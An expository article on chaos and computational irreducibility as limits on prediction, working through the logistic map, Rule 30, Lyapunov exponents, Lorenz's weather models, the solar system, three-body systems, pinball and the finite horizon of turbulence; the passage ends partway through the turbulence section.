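# Computational irreducibility and chaos as limits on predicting physical systems

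## Determinism, chaos and computation: the basic ideas

Chaos and computational irreducibility are two reasons why a physical system can follow exact laws and still be hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present state grow until they make the forecast useless. In a computationally irreducible system, no calculation can find a later state substantially faster than simulating every step. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré discovered chaos at the end of the nineteenth century in the motion of three bodies under gravity, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found it again in the 1960s in simplified models of the atmosphere. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed computational irreducibility in the 1980s, after running very simple programs whose output he could find no way to predict. Both ideas bear on how far ahead anyone can forecast the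 weather, the motion of the planets or the size of an animal population, and on whether better instruments or faster computers would extend that range.

### Laplace's predictor

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that turns the present state into a later one. The state must include everything the rule depends on, which for a planet means its velocity as well as its position. The rule is deterministic if the same state always has the same successor. A forecast takes the system's state at a starting time, called the initial condition, and predicts its state at a later time.

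If the world is deterministic, everything in it seems predictable, at least in principle. Laplace gave the classic statement of this idea in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and that can analyze all this information. To it, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace's model was astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated, with immense labor, that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, and Laplace counted the forecast as verified. The comet came in mid-March, so the forecast was accurate to within a month but not to within a day. Every forecast needs a tolerance of this kind before anyone can score it.

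Laplace did not think that people could become this predictor; in his view, the human mind will always remain infinitely far from it. But he held that the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them lies in our ignorance. This is right as far as it goes, but it leaves out how much the forecast suffers if knowledge of the initial condition is very slightly incomplete, and how much computation the "analysis" requires. Chaos concerns the first problem and irreducibility the second. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, draw the same line between systems that are unpredictable because nobody can know the initial condition with infinite precision and systems that are unpredictable because of the computing time. Two very small examples suggest that a system can have either problem without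 the other.

### A chaotic system with a formula

The logistic map is a one-line model of a population. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, the population as a share of its maximum, and the rule x' = rx(1 − x) gives the share in the next generation, where r is a fixed growth parameter. At r = 4 the map is chaotic: the motion is deterministic and stays within bounds, but nearby states separate exponentially on average. (The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent.)

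At r = 4 the map also has an exact solution, which Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann found. Write x as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ).

One step of the map doubles the angle and does nothing else. After n steps, therefore,

x_n = sin²(2ⁿθ), with θ = arcsin √x₀.

Anyone who wants the thousandth generation can put n = 1000 into this formula and skip the 999 generations before it. It looks like exactly the kind of formula that Laplace's intelligence would use. Now take two starts that differ by one unit in the sixth decimal place:

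| Step | Start 0.300000 | Start 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.91 |

By step 20 one population is near its ceiling and the other has almost died out. The reason is easiest to see in binary. Divide the angle θ by π and write the result as a binary fraction. Doubling a binary fraction moves all its digits one place to the left, and since sin² repeats every π, whatever passes the point has no effect on x. The two starts look like this:

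```
0.300000  →  .00101111001110111011 1001…
0.300001  →  .00101111001110111011 1111…
```

Each step deletes the leading binary digit. The first 20 digits are the same in both, so the two populations move together for a while. After 20 steps those digits are gone, leaving .1001… in one case and .1111… in the other. Six decimal places are equivalent to about 20 binary digits, so the map deletes them all in about 20 steps.

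This determines how much extra initial precision a longer forecast needs. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) points out that, for the bare digit shift, anyone who can measure more than k binary digits of the starting value can predict k steps. In *Initial-State Precision as a Predictive Resource*, Kim (2026) counts the extra binary digits needed to keep the whole forecast within a given tolerance up to step N. For the angle-doubling map read through a cosine, which is the logistic map at r = 4 in other coordinates, the number is N plus a constant. The tolerance changes only the constant. Requiring three correct decimals instead of one adds about seven binary digits, regardless of the forecast's length.

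In regular motion, by contrast, the required precision levels off. Kim ran the logistic map while varying r in a rhythm that never exactly repeats. The number of digits needed stayed bounded in the regular regime, grew roughly in proportion to N in the chaotic regime, and grew only like the logarithm of N in a regime between the two. These results are numerical and hold for the horizons Kim tested, whereas the one-digit-per-step law is exact.

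The formula gives no advantage in predicting from a measured start. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, proved that an error in θ grows by at most a factor of 2ⁿ over n steps under the formula. If θ is accurate to m decimals and the answer must be accurate to k decimals, the formula is reliable for (m − k) × 3.32 steps, practically the same as plain iteration. With m = 6 and k = 1 that is 16 steps, and in the table the gap first reaches 0.1 at step 18. They also show how to remove rounding error altogether by switching to an equivalent map that a computer can run exactly on fractions, and they describe the result as an unlimited horizon. The horizon is unlimited only if the start is specified exactly, because removing rounding error does not make a measured start more accurate.

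The formula takes less computation than iteration. To get x_n reliably by iteration, a computer has to carry about n digits through n steps, so the work grows at least as fast as n². The formula needs one high-precision arcsine and one multiplication, so its work grows only slightly faster than n. That growth cannot be much slower, because the answer depends on digits about n places into θ.

Such formulas are rare. *A note on Verhulst's logistic equation and related logistic maps* (2009) lists closed forms at r = −2, 2 and 4 and suggests that there may be no others. Still, the case r = 4 shows that a system can have an explicit solution and be hard to predict, so systems can't all be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (2017) uses such a scale. It starts with a gently swinging pendulum, which has an explicit solution.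 Next is a widely swinging pendulum, which the paper treats as having no explicit solution but as still easy to predict, and last is chaos. The logistic map at r = 4 belongs with the gently swinging pendulum for its solution, but with chaos for its predictability.

### An exact start without a known formula

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated in steps by one fixed rule from its own value and its neighbours' values. The elementary ones are the simplest. The grid is a single row, each cell is 0 (white) or 1 (black), and a cell's next value depends on itself and the cells to its immediate left and right. Three cells can take eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram's numbering lists the patterns from 111 down to 000 and reads the eight outputs as a binary number. For rule 30 the table is:

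| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. The black cell has the pattern 010 and stays black; its neighbours have the patterns 001 and 100 and turn black. That gives 111. For the next row, go along from the left: the five patterns are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rows take a minute with a pencil:

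```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The starting state here is a single black cell, known exactly without measurement, so a forecaster has all the information that Laplace asked for. Rule 30 is sensitive to its initial condition, in that flipping one cell changes a widening part of the pattern, but here there is no initial error to amplify.

The column directly below Rule 30's first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The obvious way to find its billionth entry is to run the automaton, which takes on the order of n² cell updates to reach row n. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column, including whether finding the nth entry takes an effort that grows at least in proportion to n. He suspected that it does, but nobody had a proof, and he had tried statistical tests and neural networks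 without success. A simpler question, whether the column eventually repeats, is also open. If it did, one could use the period to find any distant entry. The first billion entries do not repeat, but *Rule 30*, on the site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still describes the question as unproved.

The simplicity of a rule does not show whether its results can be predicted without running every step. If the three cells are p, q and r, the next value under rule 30 is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Removing the product qr gives rule 150, which differs from rule 30 in two of its eight table entries and has a complete algebraic theory. The centre column of rule 150 is always black. Wolfram gives a rule for the column beside it, in which a cell is black if its row number, written in binary and counting the starting row as 1, ends in an odd number of zeros, and white if it ends in an even number. For row one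 billion, this means checking 30 binary digits instead of updating about 10¹⁸ cells.

Mathematicians have proved the information limit of the logistic map, but the computational limit of rule 30 is a conjecture, supported by many failed attempts to find a shortcut. The two limits also have different remedies. Measuring the population more precisely lets us predict more steps of the logistic map but does not help with rule 30. A faster computer can compute more of rule 30's column, but it cannot supply the twenty-first binary digit of a population measured to six decimal places.

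### Horizons and two kinds of limit

The forecast horizon is the lead time at which a forecast's error reaches a stated tolerance. Angelidis and colleagues trace the idea to the British mathematician James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for having misled the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws. The horizon depends on the tolerance someone chooses. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) adds that a forecast within its technical limit may still be useless to the person acting on it, because usefulness depends on that person's needs and the risks they will accept.

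A practical limit is the horizon that forecasters can reach with their current measurements and models. An intrinsic limit is a horizon that stays finite however small the initial error becomes, even with a perfect model. Writers on chaos often use "intrinsic" more loosely, and Angelidis and colleagues apply it to chaos in general. In the strict sense, the logistic map has no intrinsic limit, because each additional binary digit of initial precision extends the forecast by one step. Its practical limit can still be very hard to overcome, since forecasting a hundred steps takes about 30 decimals and a thousand takes about 300, while even an exact count of a million animals gives only about six.

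Prediction has an intrinsic limit only if each further digit of precision in the initial measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the gains shrink fast enough that their total stays finite. Suppose the first extra digit extends a forecast by a day, the next by half a day, and the next by a quarter. If this pattern continues, the gains will never total more than two days, however precise the instruments. Whether real fluids behave this way is a separate question from whether they are chaotic, and it is harder to answer.

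It is also hard to tell from data which kind of limit applies. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* distinguishes the error of forecasts against observations from what it calls model-intrinsic predictability, which researchers can calculate without any observations. Model-intrinsic predictability describes the model, and it matches the predictability of the real system only to the extent that the model resembles that system.

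### States, coarse features and probabilities

A forecaster can try to predict a system's exact state, a coarse feature of that state, or the probability of an outcome, and one of these predictions may be possible when another is not.

In the logistic map, the value of r determines the long-run behaviour and how far ahead the exact state can be predicted. An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into in the long run. At r = 2 the attractor is the single value 0.5, so the long-run forecast is 0.5 from any start strictly between 0 and 1. At r = 3.3 the attractor is a pair of values, about 0.48 and 0.82, and the state alternates between them. Small errors die away here, so the exact state can be predicted indefinitely. At r = 4 the state wanders over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and no ordinary measurement of the starting state is precise enough to predict the exact state beyond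 a few dozen steps.

Coarser questions are sometimes easier to answer, but not always. In the logistic map at r = 4, a value above 0.9 is always followed by one below 0.36, and no further decimals are needed to predict this. But whether the population at step n is above or below one half depends on whether binary digits n + 1 and n + 2 of the starting angle differ. A forecaster who cannot predict the state at step n cannot answer this yes-or-no question either. In Rule 30, the left side of the pattern settles into regular stripes that one can extend without a simulation, but there is no known shortcut for the yes-or-no question of whether a given cell in the centre column is black.

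A forecaster can give accurate probabilities without predicting individual states. For almost every start at r = 4, the population spends half its time above one half and about a fifth of its time below 0.1, although a population at exactly 0.75 stays there forever. These proportions follow from the closed form and do not depend on how precisely the start is known. In the centre column of rule 30, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion. Even odds on black at a distant row are well calibrated as far as anyone has checked, but nobody has proved that the proportion tends to one half. Both systems are deterministic, so the odds describe what the forecaster does not know. Laplace understood probability in this way, as relative partly to our knowledge and partly to our ignorance.

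*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) gives an example from full-scale simulations. Running the same chaotic flow code twice from the same initial condition, but on different numbers of processors, produces slightly different rounding. Within a few time steps, the two flows can look completely different at any given moment, but their statistics should agree.

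## How fast errors grow in chaotic systems

At r = 4 the logistic map doubles a small error in the angle at every step. Other chaotic systems have other rates, and the number that describes them is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance δ₀ apart, and let δ(t) be the distance between them after a time t. On average, and while the distance is still small,

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

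The exact definition is a double limit:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ₀ → 0) of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀).

The initial distance has to go to zero first because chaotic motion is bounded, so two states can never be further apart than the attractor is wide. A system with many variables has one exponent for each independent direction of error. Almost any error has a component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates.

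A forecast fails when the error reaches the tolerance, Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. For the logistic map at r = 4, λ is ln 2 per step.

Suppose the errors in a temperature forecast double every day, so their growth rate λ is 0.69 per day. With thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees and a tolerance of 3 degrees, the prediction horizon is ln 30 / 0.69, or 4.9 days. Each tenfold improvement in thermometer accuracy adds ln 10 / ln 2 = 3.3 days, so a millionfold improvement adds 20 days. The formula contains no intrinsic limit, since each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. Doubling the tolerance adds one day, the same as doubling the thermometers' accuracy. Halving λ would double the horizon, which is why *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems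 Through Predictability* treats λ as basically determining the horizon.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the error stays small and that it grows at a single rate. The first assumption fails near the end of any forecast, when the error approaches the size of the attractor and stops growing. It can also fail from the beginning. In a system with fast small motions and slow large ones, λ may describe only the small motions, whose errors soon reach their maximum size and then have no further effect on the growth. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* concludes that λ may then be irrelevant to a forecast with a realistic initial error, and uses instead a growth rate that depends on how large the error already is. (If that rate keeps rising as errors get smaller, as it may in turbulence, the horizon can have an intrinsic limit after all.)

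The second assumption is false even for the logistic map. At r = 4, one step multiplies a small error in the population x by 4|1 − 2x|, which is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1 and nearly zero when x is close to one half. The error shrinks in about a sixth of the steps. The exponent ln 2 is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor, but the average over ten or twenty steps can be well above or below ln 2. This short-run average is called a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, and it depends on where on the attractor the forecast starts.

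Finite-time exponents matter more than λ for real forecasts, which are short. These exponents also depend on how the forecaster measures the distance between two states, for instance by wind or by temperature. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* therefore argues that a universal "doubling time" for small errors in the atmosphere is less useful than commonly believed. In *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, Vannitsem (2017) reviewed a series of atmospheric models and found that the finite-time exponents vary less as a model's resolution increases. But errors of realistic size generally grew in a complicated way, far from what the exponents would suggest.

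### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Lorenz first saw errors grow in a weather model with twelve variables, rather than in his better-known model with three equations. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates this to 1959. Many statistical forecasters believed that linear regression on past weather could predict as well as solving the physical equations. Lorenz wanted to prove them wrong, and to do so he needed artificial weather that never repeated itself.

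At one point Lorenz wanted to see part of a run in more detail, so he typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour and two simulated months later, the new weather looked nothing like the old. In his account, quoted in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), he first suspected a weak vacuum tube. Then he saw that the two runs had agreed at the start and that the difference had doubled about every four days. The printout had rounded the numbers to three decimals, while the computer had been working with more. The horizon formula fits his account well. A rounding error of 0.0005 reaches 1 after 11 doublings, or 44 days, and Lorenz recalled that the resemblance disappeared "somewhere in the second month".

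Lorenz described the result at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, where the meteorologist Jule Charney asked what would happen in a system with many more variables. Lorenz instead looked for a system with fewer. In 1961 he visited Barry Saltzman, who had a seven-variable model of convection in a fluid heated from below, and Saltzman showed him a solution that would not settle down. Four of the seven variables soon became very small. The next morning Lorenz ran the model with only the other three, and they did not settle down either, which Saltzman thought was a quirk.

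Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wrote the model as follows, where a prime means the rate of change in time:

X′ = σ(Y − X)
Y′ = rX − Y − XZ
Z′ = XY − bZ

X is the strength and direction of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The number r measures the heating and is unrelated to the r of the logistic map. Lorenz used σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, where r is slightly above 24.74, the value at which steady convection becomes unstable. With these settings, the fluid turns one way with growing swings, reverses, and keeps reversing at irregular intervals.

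To show why his convection model is unpredictable, Lorenz plotted the peak value of Z in each swing against the next peak. The points lay on a single tent-shaped curve, so each peak determines the next. But the curve is steeper than 1 everywhere, so a small difference between two peaks is always larger one swing later. He idealised the curve as M → 2M for M below one half and M → 2 − 2M above it, which is the logistic map at r = 4 in another coordinate, x = sin²(πM/2). This map turns a small difference ε into 2ᵏε after k swings, so a forecast of the model loses about one binary digit of precision per swing. A swing takes about 0.7 of the model's time units, which puts λ near 1, and direct calculation gives about 0.9. According to *Characterization of the long-time and short-time predictability of low-order models*, the average error grows faster at first and settles to steady exponential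 growth only after about 1.25 time units.

Lorenz also argued more generally that a bounded system that never repeats must be unstable. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state, and if small differences stayed small, it would repeat its history from then on. He applied this to the atmosphere cautiously, since a finite record cannot show that the atmosphere never repeats, and he said his results did not show whether prediction fails after "a few days or a few centuries".

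### The planets

The motion of the planets, Laplace's model of predictability, is also chaotic. In *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic* (1988), Sussman and Wisdom simulated the outer planets for 845 million years and found a Lyapunov time of about 20 million years for Pluto. In *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989), Jacques Laskar used equations that average over each planet's motion around its orbit and keep only the slow changes in the orbit's shape and tilt. He ran them 200 million years into the past and found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Sussman and Wisdom then integrated the whole planetary system for nearly 100 million years in *Chaotic Evolution of the Solar System* (1992) and found a similar Lyapunov time, about 4 million years.

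With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the data extends the forecast by 11.5 million years. An error of 2 centimetres in a planet's position would grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 150 million years. An error of one Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which current physics has no tested theory) would take about 530 million years to grow that large. The Sun will become a red giant in about 5 billion years, and more accurate measurements cannot make it possible to predict where the planets will be by then.

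The inner planets' orbits, however, last far longer than their Lyapunov time. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, put the half-life of Mercury's orbit at 30 to 40 billion years, nearly ten thousand Lyapunov times. They calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of a simplified model of the four inner planets and found that the smallest corresponds to a timescale of about 500 million years. They traced this slow growth to combinations of orbital quantities that stay almost constant as the planets pull on one another. Solutions that start close together soon differ in the angles of the system, such as the direction an orbit points, but the shapes of the orbits drift much more slowly. A short Lyapunov time therefore limits how far ahead the system's exact state can be predicted, but is little help in estimating when a planet will be lost.

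Laskar and Gastineau estimated the chance of losing a planet by computing about 2,500 possible futures of the solar system, each up to 5 billion years long (*Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, 2009). They used the full equations of motion, included general relativity and the Moon, and chose starting conditions that all agreed with the best available measurements. Each run took nearly four months, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (IMCCE, 2009), an account from their institute in Paris. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. Because this percentage is based on only about 25 runs, its sampling error is about a fifth of its value.

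In one simulation of the solar system, a disturbance spread and Mars came within 800 kilometres of the Earth 3.34 billion years from now, Science News reported in *Solar system's future could be bumpy*. Laskar and Gastineau restarted that simulation 201 times with small changes. Mars left the solar system in 5 of the new runs, and the other 196 all ended in a collision within 100 million years. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them and Venus hit the Earth in 18. Most of the other collisions did not involve the Earth.

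These runs treat the solar system as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars. They simulated 1,000 solar systems, each with a different random sequence of stars, and a control set in which the same stars had a thousandth of their mass. Only five of the 1,000 systems with stars lost a planet, too few for a precise comparison, so they also simulated 3,000 systems undergoing an exceptionally strong encounter, of a kind that 5% of the first set experienced. They estimate that stars raise the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by 50 to 80%, and that the Earth has about a 0.2% chance of a collision or ejection. Pluto, which is stable for 5 billion years in isolated models, has about a 5% chance of becoming unstable. Predicting the planets' long-term future therefore requires knowing which stars will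 pass, even if the solar system's current state is known perfectly.

### Three bodies and the Planck length

Three bodies of similar mass are much less orderly than a planetary system. They swing around one another until one escapes. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, measured how much precision it takes to follow the bodies until that escape. They simulated each system until it broke up, reversed all the velocities, and ran it back. Newton's laws work the same forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate calculation must return to its start. If it does not, numerical errors have grown so large that the computed motion no longer matches the true motion.

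They did this for 1,212 starts with three equal masses at rest, and repeated the failures with smaller and smaller numerical errors ε, down to 10⁻⁷⁰. The share f that still failed followed

log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15.

At the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the systems fail. Each further halving of that share takes about ten more decimal digits. For three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart, a Planck length is roughly 10⁻⁵¹ of the size of the system. At that rate, up to 5% of such triples would magnify a difference of a Planck length enough to change the outcome.

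Those triples start from rest, which is rare in nature. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that triples with more rotation are more chaotic, contrary to their expectation. Their share rose to about 30%, partly because they stay together longer. Errors grew exponentially while all three bodies interacted closely, but hardly grew while one body was far away on a long excursion.

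Both papers use the phrase "fundamentally unpredictable", which goes further than the calculation supports. The calculation applies Newton's laws at lengths where nobody knows whether they hold, and it assumes that the Planck length is the smallest possible error. Some starting conditions also don't magnify such small errors. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared starting conditions 1/320 of a Planck length apart and still found patches of regular motion among the chaotic ones. In practice, larger disturbances affect the orbits first. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that one Sun-like star a thousand parsecs away shifts the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. Between 49 and 77% of the triples, depending on their rotation, would magnify that shift to the size of the whole system within the age of the universe.

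### Pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a pinball that moves without friction between three round disks of radius R, with a gap L between any two of them. If the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.

Now send a second ball along a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). A ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, so the two outgoing directions differ by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap they are at least 2L dθ apart, and since cos θ is never more than 1,

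new gap ≥ (2L/R) × old gap.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball may hit that disk squarely while the other misses it.

The factor of 5 is a lower bound. It leaves out the gap that existed before the bounce and the angle at which the two paths were already separating. For a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two disks, including both gives a factor of about 6.9. The table shows how many bounces it takes for an error to reach 2 cm:

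| Initial error | Bounces, factor 5 | Bounces, factor 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| An atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| Quantum minimum (about 10⁻¹⁷ m) | 21.9 | 18.3 |

Heninger treats the size of an atom as the smallest possible error and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. But the principle allows far more precision than that for an object as heavy as a pinball. The product of the uncertainties in position and velocity must be at least ħ/2m, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass. For an 80-gram ball, this is about 7 × 10⁻³⁴ m²/s. If the ball moves at one metre per second, the best trade-off between the two uncertainties leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the next disk. Quantum mechanics therefore limits prediction to about 20 bounces. The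 12-bounce limit comes from the difficulty of positioning a ball more precisely than the size of its atoms.

Heninger's argument still holds after this correction, because seven more decimal places add only about ten more bounces. Using quantum mechanics for the forecast does not help either. He explains that the ball's wave function spreads at the same rate as the classical error, until it covers the whole table and gives only probabilities. He concludes that the limit applies to any intelligence, however capable. Pinball's horizon is finite because physics sets a minimum δ₀, so, as with the logistic map, the limit is not intrinsic in the strict sense.

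### Why long simulations can still be useful

A computer rounds its numbers at every step, and chaos magnifies rounding errors just as it magnifies measurement errors. Laskar and Gastineau's simulations lasted up to about 1,000 Lyapunov times, so none of them can match the true future of its exact starting conditions. Each may still be very close to the true future of slightly different starting conditions, a property mathematicians call shadowing.

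In the angle-doubling map, a trajectory computed with small errors stays close to an exact trajectory from a slightly different start. Suppose the computer tries to double y₀ but makes a small error e₀, giving 2y₀ + e₀. Exact doubling from y₀ + e₀/2 gives the same result. Moving the start by a further e₁/4 accounts for the next error, e₁, then e₂/8 for the one after that, and so on. These shifts can be so small because the map doubles any change in the start at every step, which is also why the forecast fails. If no single error is larger than ε, the shifts add up to at most ε, and the exact trajectory from the shifted start stays within ε of the computed one forever.

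Motter and Campbell apply shadowing to Lorenz's printout and conclude that the run from the rounded numbers was just as representative of his model as the original. But shadowing does not restore the ability to forecast, because nobody knows in advance which starting point the computer's run will correspond to. Shadowing is also not guaranteed in every system. The proof works well where the error in each direction steadily grows or steadily shrinks, but it can fail where the error in a direction switches between the two.

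Boekholt and colleagues say that there is still no sound theoretical basis for trusting long simulations of bodies under gravity, so the case for trusting them is partly empirical. They computed the lifetimes of their three-body systems with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷⁰. The same starting conditions could give very different lifetimes at the two tolerances, but a standard statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions of lifetimes.

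## Why weather and turbulence have a finite forecast horizon

The single-rate horizon formula suits a system in which all errors grow at about the same speed, but air moves on many scales. A cyclone a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, which contain gusts, which contain swirls a few millimetres across. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recounts the 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In that talk, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of cyclones double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double sooner, and errors in the turbulence inside the clouds double sooner still.

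The talk was an informal version of a technical paper Lorenz had published in 1969. His three-variable model of 1963 can't show the effect, because it doesn't describe how motions of different sizes act on one another. In the 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed that some deterministic fluids have a horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", and such a horizon is an intrinsic limit in the strict sense.

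### Lorenz's argument, scale by scale

Suppose a forecaster knows a turbulent flow perfectly, except for eddies (swirls) below a certain size. The forecast of those small eddies bears no relation to the real ones, so its error is saturated, meaning that it is as large as the difference between two eddies picked at random and cannot grow. Because eddies push on one another, this error spreads to eddies twice as large, and the forecast of those is wrong too after roughly the time one of them takes to turn over once. The error then spreads to eddies twice as large again, and eventually to the ones the forecaster cares about.

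The horizon is therefore a sum of turnover times, one for each doubling in size. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, works out the sum for three-dimensional turbulence. Let ℓ be the size of an eddy and k its wavenumber, which is proportional to 1/ℓ. The energy spectrum E(k) describes how the flow's kinetic energy is spread over wavenumbers. In the theory of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3) over a wide range of sizes. The energy of eddies of about size ℓ is roughly k × E(k), and energy goes as the square of the speed u, so

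u² ∝ k × k^(−5/3) = k^(−2/3), which gives u ∝ k^(−1/3) ∝ ℓ^(1/3).

The turnover time τ is the size divided by the speed:

τ = ℓ/u ∝ ℓ^(2/3).

Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest eddies have size L and turnover time τ_L, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

T = τ_L (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ_L / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ_L.

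Each time the size of the smallest eddies that the instruments can resolve is halved, the forecast horizon grows by 0.63 times as much as it did with the previous halving. The factor of 2.7 assumes that an error takes exactly one turnover to spread to eddies twice as large. It might take two turnovers or half of one, which would change the total horizon but leave it finite.

The same sum limits what a finer model can achieve. A weather model divides the air into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models when Palmer wrote, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. That assumption introduces an error at the scale of the box, even when the observations are perfect.

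### Why the spectrum matters

With a steeper spectrum, E(k) ∝ k^(−3), the small eddies have much less energy. The same steps give u² ∝ k^(−2), so u ∝ ℓ, and the turnover time ℓ/u is the same at every size. Every halving now adds as much as the one before:

| Smallest eddies the forecaster knows | Horizon in units of τ_L, k^(−5/3) | Horizon in units of τ_L, k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 1 | 1 |
| L/4 | 1.63 | 2 |
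| L/8 | 2.03 | 3 |
| L/16 | 2.28 | 4 |
| L/1,024 | 2.68 | 10 |
| L/1,048,576 | 2.70 | 20 |
| No lower limit | 2.70 | infinite |

The last column shows ordinary chaos. Since u is proportional to ℓ, halving the size of the unknown eddies also halves the initial error in the wind. Each halving of the error adds the same amount of time to the forecast horizon, as each extra binary digit does in the logistic map. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's theory for a general spectrum k^(−n). The turnover time is proportional to ℓ^((3−n)/2), so the sum of turnover times is finite whenever n is less than 3.

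The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the change near 400 kilometres, with k^(−3) above that size and k^(−5/3) below it. Suppose that an error takes a time τ to double in scale everywhere above 400 kilometres. An error from the smallest eddies needs 2.7τ to reach 400 kilometres and four more doublings, at τ each, to reach 6,400 kilometres, for a total of 6.7τ. If τ is two to three days, about the time in which errors in cyclones double, the forecast limit is 13 to 20 days. This estimate is too rough to narrow that range, but it shows that a k^(−3) spectrum at large scales does not remove the limit as long as the small scales have the shallower spectrum.

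Lorenz's picture also predicts how an error should grow along the way. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, an error δ in the wind speed saturates eddies whose size is proportional to δ³ and whose turnover time is proportional to δ². The growth rate is one over the turnover time, so halving the error makes it grow four times as fast. Hence dδ/dt = c/δ for some constant c, and

δ² = δ₀² + 2ct.

The error energy, δ², grows linearly with time instead of exponentially. It reaches the tolerance Δ² at T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/2c, so reducing the initial error δ₀ to zero only raises T to Δ²/2c.

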